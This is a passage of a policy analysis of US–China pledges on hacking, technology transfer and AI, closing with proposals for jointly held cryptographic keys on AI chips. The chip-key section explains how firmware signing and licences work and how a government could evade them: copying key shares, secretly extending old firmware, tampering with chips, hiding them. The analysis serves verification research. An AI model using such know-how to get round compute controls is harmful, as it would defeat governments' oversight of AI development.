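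For almost two years after that, prosecutors announced no new Chinese hacking case. Hinck and Maurer count a gap of more than three years, ending in August 2017. That month, authorities arrested Yu Pingan, a Chinese national accused of hacking three companies with rare malware also linked to the OPM breach. Part of the gap may reflect China's compliance, since prosecutors had fewer new thefts to charge and little reason to disturb a deal that seemed to be working.

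The Boyusec indictment that November is harder to explain this way. Prosecutors did not mention the Chinese state, which left Beijing free to deny any role, and Boyusec disbanded within about a month. Hinck and Maurer write that Washington avoided a formal accusation because its earlier hacking charges covered only conduct before September 2015, but their table dates the Boyusec hacking to as late as May 2017. It seems more likely that prosecutors had a case from after the pledge but either could not prove the state's role in court or chose not to allege it. ASPI adds that American officials did warn their Chinese counterparts about backsliding sometime after October 2017.

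Sanctions did not follow either. The administration had considered announcing financial sanctions with the APT10 charges in December 2018. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked them because he feared they would derail trade talks, according to a *Washington Post* report that Goldsmith and Williams cite. By then Washington had sanctioned Iran, North Korea and Russia for hacking. China was different because it could retaliate against American companies that depend on its market. In *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was still urging Congress to make the Treasury use the 2015 order against Chinese entities involved in spying or theft. The Treasury has sanctioned several Chinese hacking companies since 2024, but mainly over intrusions into infrastructure and telephone networks.

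The same thing happened in December 2025, when, to protect a trade truce, the administration halted a plan to sanction the MSS over Salt Typhoon, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025). Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) concluded that the administration put trade with Beijing ahead of striking back at Chinese hackers. Salt Typhoon did not break the pledge, but Chinese officials could reasonably infer that Washington would hesitate to punish commercial theft too.

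The threat faded over several years, so this explanation only loosely fits the return in late 2017. The end of the ministerial dialogue can't have caused the return, because the two sides met in October 2017 and still planned another round for 2018. In remarks posted by WestExec, Lisa Monaco, Obama's former homeland security adviser, said more generally that deterrence has to be "strategic, coordinated, and sustained".

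### Do indictments deter?

Goldsmith and Williams called the indictment strategy "a magnificent failure" a week after the APT10 charges. They argue that an indictment embarrasses a few hackers and keeps them from travelling, while the theft brings China billions of dollars. A trial is unlikely. Hinck and Maurer studied charges against 93 foreigners from China and four other countries, in cases with known or suspected state links, and found that only 6% had been arrested. Goldsmith and Williams also think that charges without punishment can do harm by showing other governments that the United States knows who stole from it and will do little about it. Williams repeated the argument after the Equifax charges in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*, calling indictments alone a "hopelessly anemic response".

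In 2016, while still in office, Carlin said the indictment of the PLA officers and the sanctions order had led directly to the agreement with Xi, CyberScoop reported. By January 2019, after he had left government, he was more modest, saying that criminal action alone would not solve the problem and "that was never the strategy", according to FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019). He wanted the administration to sanction foreign companies that benefit from stolen secrets. In WJCT's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don’t They Deter Cyberattacks?*, he added that detailed charges help businesses weigh the risks of working with Chinese partners.

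John Demers, who held Carlin's old post, defended the charges at the same event. He said an indictment shows that the government can prove its accusation in court. He also argued that the great majority of his department's economic espionage cases involved China, so the rest of the world was not stealing commercial secrets and a norm against it must exist. This second argument is weak, since China's share of those cases depends on where American investigators look, and other countries may refrain because they lack the hackers to steal secrets or the industries to use them.

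Neither side thinks that charges alone can stop China, but they disagree about whether charges add anything to other measures. Carlin can cite 2014, when intrusions began to fall soon after the PLA indictment and well before Obama signed the sanctions order. Against that, Goldsmith and Williams can cite the continued rise in hacking in 2018, even as charges multiplied. Both could be right if the effect wears off. Beijing had never seen such an indictment in 2014 and could not know what would follow, but by 2018 it had seen that little did. Arrests may have more effect than charges. Hinck and Maurer cite later reporting that Chinese officials took the arrest of Su Bin in Canada, a month after the PLA indictment, more seriously than the indictment itself.

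### A promise each side could read its own way

Burke also suggests that the undefined line between commercial and national-security hacking weakened the pledge. A Chinese official who orders the theft of technology with both civilian and military uses may sincerely believe the pledge allows it. Burke adds that under Trump the United States began to treat economic security as national security, as China already did, which made it harder for Washington to insist on the distinction.

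The pledge's wording may explain what the hackers went after, but it can't explain why hacking fell and then rose, because the wording did not change between 2015 and 2018. Experts told Geller that the renewed hacking had expanded to technology with both commercial and military uses, and FireEye's Christopher Porter said the agreement had set "a narrow norm" that Beijing kept working around. Trimble's navigation technology fits that pattern. But prosecutors say Hainan's hackers also helped Chinese state firms to win railway contracts, which does not fit it.

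### When does cheating pay?

A simple model shows how China could have kept the pledge in 2015 and broken it in 2018 without any change in what its leaders wanted. Cheating pays when

gain > chance of being caught × penalty if caught.

The penalty here means only the punishment that China would avoid by complying. The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Situation | Gain | Chance of being caught | Penalty if caught | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
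|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 50% | 40 | 20 | No |
| Only the gain rises | 13 | 50% | 40 | 20 | No |
| Only the chance of being caught falls | 10 | 30% | 40 | 12 | No |
| Only the penalty falls | 10 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | No |
| 2018, with all three changes | 13 | 30% | 25 | 7.5 | Yes |

It takes at least two of these changes to make cheating worthwhile. For instance, if the gain stays at 10 while the other two fall, the expected penalty drops to 7.5, which is less than the gain. So the pledge could have failed even if FireEye was right that stolen technology was not becoming more valuable to China.

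Rustici's argument about tariffs implies a smaller penalty for cheating. Suppose 15 of the 40 points in 2015 stood for tariffs that China expected only if it cheated. If Washington imposes those tariffs anyway, they no longer give China a reason to comply, and the penalty falls to 25. Tariffs could still discourage hacking if China believed that Washington would lift them once the hacking stopped. Segal and Laskai report that the Trump administration made easing the trade war conditional on an end to state-sponsored attacks on commercial networks. But Trump also complained constantly about the trade deficit, as Goldsmith and Williams note, so Beijing had reason to doubt that stopping the hacking would be enough.

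The model's biggest weakness is that it treats China as a single decision-maker. A contractor in Chengdu may earn a good living from stolen files while the penalty falls on an exporter in Shenzhen. Kozy says the MSS tolerates it when its contractors also hack for personal profit. Theft can therefore continue even when it does the country more harm than good, unless leaders in Beijing work to stop it.

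### What can outsiders tell apart?

The timing rules out some triggers, such as the July 2018 tariffs, but it cannot separate causes that developed together. By the end of 2017, the MSS had had two years to expand, the threat of sanctions had faded, and a trade conflict was looming. Each would lead to more hacking at about the same time, and there is no comparable case in which one of them was absent.

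If China's restraint depended on good relations, commercial theft should have dropped during the trade truce of 2025, whereas the truce should have made little difference if the MSS had simply replaced the PLA. Outsiders can't tell which happened because nobody publishes a regular count that separates commercial theft from other spying.

Evidence about intentions is even harder to get. If Xi had sincerely ordered a halt in 2015 and dropped the order in 2017, investigators would have seen fewer intrusions, some continued theft by units that were slow to obey, and then a rise in intrusions. They would have seen much the same if he had told the MSS to carry on quietly while it built up its staff. To tell which happened, they would need the orders themselves or an official who had read them.

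## How have other technology promises between the two governments fared?

The 2015 pledge is fairly typical of the technology promises the two governments have made to each other. Their wording was usually loose enough for each side to say it was complying, and Washington has accused China of breaking most of the promises it received. China had a better record on tariff cuts and soybean purchases, which required little sacrifice and could be checked by anyone at a port.

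### Pledges modelled on the 2015 text

Within two months of the summit, China had made a similar pledge to Britain and joined the G20's version. The G20 text, which Morrison quotes, is a little stricter than the US–China pledge because it leaves out the word "knowingly". But like the two governments' broader 2015 declaration on intellectual property, it only states what countries *should* not do. Germany got its own commitment from China in 2016, Australia in April 2017, as ASPI records, and Canada in June 2017.

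In 2018 the institute, with American and German partners, published a study of how well China had kept these promises to the United States, Germany and Australia. The study concluded that China was clearly or probably in breach in all three cases, according to The Strategist's summary, *Hacking for ca$h* (2018).

The evidence for Germany and Australia is thinner than that conclusion suggests. A German industry association found in July 2017 that cyber espionage affected 53% of German companies and cost them €55 billion a year, but those figures are not specific to China. The largest loss cited for Australia, an estimated £800 million reportedly suffered by the mining company Rio Tinto, came to light in 2012, five years before the Australian agreement. The main example from after the agreement is a hack of the Australian National University, which is not a company. Australia's security service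 kept reporting commercial cyber espionage in its annual reports but did not name China.

Stronger evidence emerged in November 2018, when two Australian media companies investigated and reported that China had sharply escalated its attacks on Australian firms that year (AFP, *Surge in China theft of Australia company secrets*, 2018). The media companies blamed the MSS for Operation Cloud Hopper, another name for APT10's attacks on managed service providers. When US prosecutors charged two APT10 hackers a month later, the British and Australian governments also publicly blamed China.

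The pledges to Washington, London and Canberra may therefore have failed together. They are not three independent tests, because one decision to hack service providers would have broken all of them.

Germany and Australia could have helped test whether fear of punishment restrained China. Neither had threatened China with sanctions as the United States had, so if fear mattered, China should have hacked their companies more freely. Nobody has published the before-and-after counts needed to check. The Strategist does argue that pressure matters, quoting the study's view that China had become focused and skilful enough to reduce Western frustration "to levels that will be tolerated".

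### Eight promises on technology transfer

A government can also obtain foreign technology without hacking, by approving a foreign company's factory only if the company forms a joint venture with a local partner and shares its designs. American officials call this forced technology transfer. When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, it promised not to make investment approvals conditional on such transfers. Morrison lists eight later commitments that China made to the United States.

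| Year | Occasion | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Strategic and Economic Dialogue | Individual companies will agree the terms of technology transfer between themselves |
| 2011 | Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade | China does not and will not mandate transfer, and its plans for electric vehicles will not require it |
| 2012 | Xi's US visit as vice president | The government will not make transfer a condition of market access |
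| 2012 | Strategic and Economic Dialogue | Both governments will hold intensive talks on carrying out the promise from Xi's visit |
| 2012 | Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade | China will correct any ministry or local documents that conflict with the promise |
| 2014 | Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade | Companies are free to decide whether to license their intellectual property |
| 2015 | Xi's state visit | Neither government will advance "generally applicable" policies that require transfer as a condition of doing business |
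| 2016 | Xi's US visit | Same wording as in 2015 |

In its report on China's WTO compliance, the US Trade Representative said that serious American concerns remained at the beginning of 2017 despite "repeated, high-level bilateral commitments". It had raised the problem in every annual report since 2002. American negotiators also asked for the same promise eight times, which suggests that they did not believe the first one.

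As early as 2002, the Trade Representative had described how China could keep pressing companies for technology despite a promise to stop. China had removed the formal requirements from its laws, but the revised laws still "encouraged" technology transfer, and officials had wide discretion over which investments to approve. An official who wanted a company's design could delay its application until it offered to share the design, and no document would record a demand. The 2015 wording does not cover such a case well, because pressure on a single company is not a "generally applicable" policy.

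In China's defense, the Institute for China-America Studies, a think tank in Washington, argued that the promises on technology transfer were only "best endeavor" efforts with no legal force, and that China's investment rules were consistent with its WTO agreements (ICAS 2018). It accepted that action had not followed the promises. No WTO panel had ruled that the investment rules broke those agreements. Morrison notes that the United States never brought a WTO case against forced technology transfer itself, though it challenged China's licensing rules in March 2018 and the European Union brought a case over some transfer policies. The American finding of non-compliance therefore came from the same office that used it to justify tariffs.

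This defence is stronger as a legal argument than as a reason to trust the next promise. If China regards a statement by its president as a promise only to try, American negotiators should give similar statements less weight.

### The 2020 trade deal

American negotiators tried to fix these weaknesses in the "Phase One" trade agreement, which Trump and Vice Premier Liu He signed on January 15, 2020. The agreement is a long legal text with a chapter on technology transfer and a procedure for disputes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), it bars the Chinese government from formally or informally requiring or pressuring companies to transfer technology. Informal pressure includes an official delaying a company's application. China also agreed not to support investments abroad that target technologies listed in its industrial plans. As with hacking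 in 2015, China promised not to do something it denied doing.

The agreement treats hacking as one way of stealing a trade secret, and it makes the theft itself, the hardest thing to prove, easier to establish in civil cases. If the owner of a secret shows that another company had an opportunity to obtain it and is using materially the same information, the accused company has to prove that it did not steal the secret. This can help even a victim that can't show who broke into its network, but only if the victim can identify a suspicious rival product.

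If the two governments cannot settle a complaint within 90 days, the complaining side may take proportionate action of its own. No neutral body decides who is right, but this is still stronger enforcement than in the 2015 agreement, which had no penalty.

The easiest part of the deal to judge is China's promise to increase its purchases of American goods and services by at least $200 billion above 2017 levels over 2020 and 2021. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, China met about 57% of the total commitment and 60% of the part for goods. The pandemic and China's efforts to find other suppliers of food and energy partly explain the shortfall.

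Nobody has a comparable figure for technology promises. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025), another Washington think tank, judged that China had not fully met its commitments on intellectual property or technology transfer. ITIF was urging the US government to restrict Chinese imports at the time, and its table lists only the commitments it considers unmet, so the table is not a balanced score. China did ban forced technology transfer in a foreign investment law that took effect in January 2020, which was at least a formal step towards compliance.

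The US Trade Representative waited until October 2025 to open an investigation into how China had carried out the deal. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still asking what the office might do if it found that China had not complied. The deal's 90-day dispute procedure had not led to a quick ruling, perhaps because American officials cared more about other quarrels with China. Beijing said in an April 2025 white paper that it had honoured its side, while American export controls and sanctions had undermined the agreement.

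### What China did deliver

China largely kept one technology promise from the Obama years. In November 2014, Obama and Xi settled their differences over expanding the Information Technology Agreement, a WTO deal that abolishes tariffs on electronics. WTO members completed the expansion in December 2015, adding 201 products, including newer semiconductors. China began cutting its tariffs in September 2016 and continued in yearly steps.

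This promise was easy to keep because Chinese factories wanted cheaper components and China's electronics exporters gained from lower tariffs elsewhere. It was also easy to check, because tariff rates are public and importers soon notice if customs officers charge the old rate. But the agreement did not protect the wider electronics trade. From 2018 the United States put Section 301 tariffs on many of the same products, and China retaliated.

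In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tons of soybeans, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). But he said it was behind on its pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods, and US officials complained that deliveries of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, were falling short.

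China kept one promise and fell behind on the others. What China gives up by complying explains this better than ease of checking does, because both governments can count soybeans, beef and rare earths as they cross the border. China needs soybeans for animal feed, and its state-owned traders will buy American ones if the government tells them to. But its control over rare earths is its strongest leverage in a trade dispute, and it gives up some of that leverage with every ton it ships. Checking does provide an early and undisputed figure for the shortfall, which nobody can produce for stolen trade secrets.

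### American chip controls

China also has complaints about American promises. In the economic part of the September 2015 package, Washington said it would encourage exports of commercial high technology to civilian users in China. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips there, including to ordinary companies. US officials say that the chips could help the Chinese armed forces and that the controls protect national security. That may be true, but Washington decides for itself how far the national security exception extends, as does a Chinese official who regards stolen jet-engine designs as a matter of national security.

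The two governments had a similar argument over the tariff truce they reached in Geneva in May 2025. Within three weeks Trump accused China of violating it, and American officials complained about slow exports of rare earths. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the United States had undermined the truce by issuing new guidance against using Chinese AI chips and halting sales of chip-design software. The published truce covered tariffs and Chinese countermeasures but did not mention American chip controls, so China's complaint rested more on the spirit of the deal than on its text.

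In November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened export controls again, this time including chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Analysts who spoke to CNA thought the new curbs would test the truce (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the meeting.

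This record gives Chinese officials good reason to expect the United States to keep adding controls during a truce, although it does not show that Washington broke a clear written promise on chips after 2015.

### Understandings on AI since 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the governments held no further official AI dialogue for more than two years.

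The two governments did agree on one principle in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both gave up very little by agreeing, since neither had expressed any wish to hand that decision to a machine. The principle also covers only the final decision, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly warned of incoming missiles would still be complying with it. Neither side offered the other any way to inspect its nuclear command system.

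The US and China gave different accounts of what they agreed on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The White House fact sheet covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors. A few days later, China's Foreign Ministry said the presidents had agreed to something broader and less specific, a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

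Beijing's accounts of the Trump-Xi summit, unlike Washington's, did not mention rare earths. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* suggests that Beijing may have left them out to keep its options open. In 2015, by contrast, the two governments negotiated matching texts on hacking.

They came closer to that in September. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI. Xi then made a state visit to Washington. According to an American fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI is "super intelligence") and would hold the next exchange by November. They also agreed to create a communication channel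 for AI incidents. Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so it has firmer support than Bessent's protocol. Neither announced a signed AI safety pact, although some websites reported one.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides have not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. The channel may still work. The cybercrime hotline announced in September 2015 was also vague at first, and the two sides took about a year to settle its procedures and launch it.

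Most outside analysts did not expect much more. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) advised low expectations before the summit because earlier engagement had produced little but frustration. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon because both countries treat AI as an area of economic and military competition.

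The most ambitious promise came out of the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, 2026, and it has the weakest documentation. The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AsiaOne reported. In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck on its own would break the broader rule but probably not the narrower one.

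The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not settle which version is right. It reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military AI. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

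The 2015 pledge was loose, but it was more precise than any of these AI understandings, so an accuser at least knew what to prove. Anyone who accused China or the United States of breaking the Shenzhen understanding would first have to establish what Trump and Xi had agreed, and whether an officer who approves an AI system's recommendation in two seconds counts as human involvement.

The incident channel is a more modest test. Each government will know whether the other answers its calls, but it may never learn of an incident the other decides not to report.

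## How would shared AI chip keys work, and which breaches could be seen?

The AI understandings of 2024 to 2026 gave neither government any technical means of constraining the other, but shared chip keys would. If AI chips accepted only instructions that both governments had signed, neither could change the chips' rules alone. Each government would soon notice if the other refused to sign, but might never notice if the other had copied its key. Researchers have proposed several designs for such a scheme, but nobody has built one.

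### How a chip checks a signature

A digital signature depends on two matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign files. Anyone who has the public key can check a signature but cannot produce a new one. If someone changes even one character of a signed file, the signature no longer matches.

When an AI chip starts up, it loads firmware, the low-level software that controls it. A chip with a feature called secure boot first uses a public key to check the firmware's signature, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. Similar features stop iPhones from installing unauthorised apps, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already checks its firmware this way, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

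Firmware constrains everything a running chip does, so whoever holds the private key can change the chip's behaviour long after its sale. The key holder could sign an update that makes the chip log its work or limits how many chips can work together, then sign another that removes both measures. The chip checks only the signature, so it would accept a harmful or unauthorised update if the signature were valid. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) warns that anyone who obtained the manufacturer's key could make modified firmware look legitimate.

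A chip can also require a signed operating licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares licences to temporary passwords. Each one unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another. In one design Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building the public key that verifies licences permanently into the chip's circuits. The chip would also generate a new random number for each licence, so that an operator could not reuse an old one.

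The holder of a licence key can therefore shut down chips by doing nothing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as an advantage because it would let governments pause AI development on chips that companies have already installed. A government would not see it as an advantage if its rival held the key.

### Splitting a key between governments

Suppose the private key is 42, though a real key would be far too long to guess. To require both governments to recover it, a dealer gives the United States a random number from 0 to 99, say 77, and gives China 65. The two shares add up to 142, whose last two digits are the key. Neither share reveals anything about the key by itself, because the other could be any number from 0 to 99.

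A different method lets any two of three holders sign. The dealer draws the line y = 42 + 13x, which crosses the vertical axis at the key, 42. The United States gets the point (1, 55), China gets (2, 68) and a third party gets (3, 81). Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the key, but infinitely many lines pass through any one point.

The holders should never put the key back together, since whoever did so could keep it. Instead, each holder can compute part of a signature, and they can combine the parts. Alternatively, each government could have its own complete key, and the chip could require several signatures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes this approach, with manufacturers loading the public keys of major states into each device during assembly. Separate keys also leave a clearer record,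 because each signature shows whose key produced it.

| Signatures needed | Can one government act alone? | Can one government block? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments | No | Yes | Against one-sided changes |
| Any two of three holders | No | No | Against deadlock and lost shares |
| Either government | Yes | No | Against a rival shutting down chips |

If both governments must sign each update, neither can secretly loosen the rules for its own chips or push a harmful update onto the other's. But either can block all updates by refusing to sign, and losing one share of the key would also block them.

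If any two of three holders can sign, the third party can break ties and the scheme still works if one share is lost, but any two holders can also outvote the remaining one. China would be unlikely to accept an American ally as the third holder, and the United States would likewise object to a close partner of China. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one, the other holders could approve rules that slow down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state.

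Adding a third holder also creates another share to steal. A government that already has one share needs to copy only one more to sign alone. If it has a 10% chance of copying any given share, and the chances are independent, its chance of success is 10% when both governments must sign. With three holders, it can try to copy either of the other two shares, which raises its chance to 19%.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough for a licence. A chip would then shut down only if all of them refused. But each government could also license its own forbidden work, so this arrangement is better suited to licences that keep ordinary chips running than to changes to the rules.

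### What the research proposals cover

A *flex HEGs memo* (2024) on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio describes firmware that several parties would have to renew together. Flex HEGs, or "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", put a separate security processor alongside an AI chip to check or restrict what the chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) leaves open who would set the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses chips that would start a training run only after all parties had approved it.

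*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes licences and approval of individual computing jobs. A regulator could renew a chip's licence if, for example, samples of its memory matched the work its operator had declared. Job approval is stricter, because the chip would need a valid signature for every job. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to five years of research and development. They warn that the verifier might need substantial access to a developer's algorithms, which American and Chinese AI companies would be very reluctant to show to a rival government.

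*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more attention to who controls the keys. Today the hardware vendor usually decides which firmware a chip will accept. If China did not trust an American vendor with that power, the parties might be able to transfer it by revoking the vendor's key, so that chips no longer accepted it. They would also need to generate the new keys securely, because the transfer would achieve nothing if the designer or manufacturer kept a copy.

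Once somebody discovers that a key has been stolen, revocation also limits the damage, because chips stop accepting that key. Revocation is harder if the public key is a permanent part of the circuits, as in the off-switch design. Such a chip would need spare keys or some other way to replace a compromised one.

Even a perfect arrangement for the keys would depend on the chip checking signatures correctly. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in related security technologies from Intel and AMD. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but others are permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

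Work from 2026 has not closed these gaps. Ansari rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and notes that no prototype exists. Researchers have not settled how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, what happens when one doesn't respond, or how much delay the approvals would add. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include firmware-based licences, but the comparison has no category for keys that governments hold jointly.

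A scheme would also take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. During those five and a half to eight years, most AI chips in use would not need anyone's signature.

### What trace would each breach leave?

A US–China scheme would need at least four promises. The timings in the table are rough judgements, since nobody has tested such a scheme.

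| Promise | Trace of a breach | Who would see it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not copy the other's key share | Signs of a break-in, a forged signature, or nothing | The share's owner or its intelligence agencies | Possibly never |
| Do not sign outside the agreed procedure | An unlogged signature, or chips running the wrong firmware | Both governments, if chips report their firmware | Days for chips that report, possibly never for hidden ones |
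| Do not withhold signatures for leverage | A missed deadline | Both governments and chip operators | At the deadline |
| Do not tamper with chips | Physical damage, failed checks or missing chips | Inspectors | Weeks to years, depending on the number of chips |

**Copying a key share.** A key share is only a number, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. The owner may find signs of the break-in or a signature it never made. If each government has its own complete key, officials can compare a suspicious signature with their own records. If three holders have shares of a single key, a forged signature may look just like one the other two holders made legitimately, and the victim would then think it had been outvoted.

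The thief also has little reason to reveal the forgery, and could hide it by using the copied share only on chips in its own data centres, where the victim would never see the signature. The proposals offer more ways to limit the damage than to detect the theft. *Near-Term Enforcement* suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, so that one stolen key is not enough. Governments could also replace the shares on a fixed schedule, which would make old copies useless even if nobody had discovered them. However, a thief who still had access could copy the new shares.

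**Signing outside the procedure.** When both governments must sign, neither can produce a valid signature alone unless it has copied the other's share of the key. The risk comes from exceptions to that rule. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each firmware version expires after, for example, three months. Every signatory must approve a new version, but a smaller number can extend the current one so that a disagreement does not shut down every chip.

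Suppose the two governments approve stricter firmware, and one of them secretly extends the old version for some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer version exists. They could report which version they are running, but that government could claim that those chips had been lost in transit, which is believable only if some chips really do go missing. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a secure signing device that numbers its signatures and will not produce two that conflict, though they leave the details to further research.

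Having only two signatories makes the problem worse, because a majority requires both. If extensions need both signatures, either government can pressure the other by threatening to withhold the signature the other's chips need, while if they need only one, either can secretly extend the old rules. With a third signatory, extensions could require two of the three signatures, but any two signatories could then pressure the third.

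**Withholding signatures** would be the easiest breach to see, because both governments and the chip operators would know when the current firmware or licences expired. The motive would be much harder to establish, since a government that refused to sign could say that it had found a safety problem or that its signing equipment had failed. Compliance would therefore be easier to judge if the agreement set a deadline for signing and listed the permitted reasons for refusal, instead of forbidding refusals meant as "leverage".

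Some proposals would deliberately create this leverage. Aarne and Petrie discuss a mutual veto that a country behind in AI could use to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Negotiators would have to decide whether refusing to sign was a breach or a right.

They could also give up the veto. Baker and colleagues describe a system in which a government licenses its own chips through a small, known group of approving chips, while the other side monitors all communication with that group. The other side sees every licence but cannot refuse one, so it can't hold the chips hostage, but it also can't stop a forbidden training run.

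**Tampering with chips.** Each government would have physical control of the chips in its own country, so the other would depend on inspections and on reports from the chips. Those reports would be reliable only if the chips were secure. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the private key a chip uses to identify itself could fake the chip's location. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips regularly confirm to a trusted authority that nobody has tampered with them, but accepts that firmware measures will not provide perfect security.

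Random inspections work well against tampering on a large scale. If inspectors check a fraction p of all chips, and someone has altered n of them, the chance that at least one altered chip is in the sample is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie apply this to newly made devices. If testers examine one device in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Suppose inspectors check a random 1% of installed chips every month. If 100 chips have been altered, the inspectors have a 63% chance of picking at least one in the first month. If 10 have been altered, the chance is about 10% in the first month and 70% over a year. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise tampering and that the owner lets them examine whichever chips they choose.

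Training a large model in secret would take many altered chips, so inspectors would have a good chance of finding some of them. Stealing a powerful model might take only one altered chip, as Aarne and Petrie note, and inspectors could easily miss it.

A government could also hide chips from the inspectors. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that authorities would notice if many registered chips stopped reporting their location. But they would get no such warning about older chips that had never been registered, and developers are getting better at combining old and new chips in one training run.

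Outsiders already struggle to account for existing AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located facilities holding only 15% of the total. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Shared keys would not help with a hidden chip that never checks for a signature.

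### How quickly must a breach come to light?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show why the speed of detection matters. They give continued cooperation a value of 1. A government that cheats starts an AI race, which it may win, lose or see end in a catastrophe for both sides. Cooperation is the better choice if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first cheater wins < 1.

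If winning is worth 1.5 and the race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, a government should cheat only if it has at least a 74% chance of winning. That threshold falls to 56% if winning is worth 2. Quick detection keeps the cheater's chance of winning closer to 50%, because the other side can respond before the cheater builds up a lead. The model treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie accept that this is unrealistic and can make cheating look less tempting than it is.

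They conclude that an agreement that only monitors chips would probably be more stable than one that locks them. If one government catches the other cheating under a monitoring agreement, it can drop its own limits at once. If the chips are locked, the cheating government could refuse to sign the update needed to release its rival's chips.

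## Have the two governments stolen cryptographic keys before?

Spies linked to each government have stolen cryptographic secrets, usually from private companies that held them for other people. These cases are better evidence about chip keys than commercial hacking is, because a spy who steals a key wants access to everything the key protects. The table lists the four main cases.

| Case | Alleged or known culprit | What they obtained | Main public evidence | When the victims learned of it |
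|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2011 | China | Data behind SecurID login codes | A US general's statement and later technical links | During the attack |
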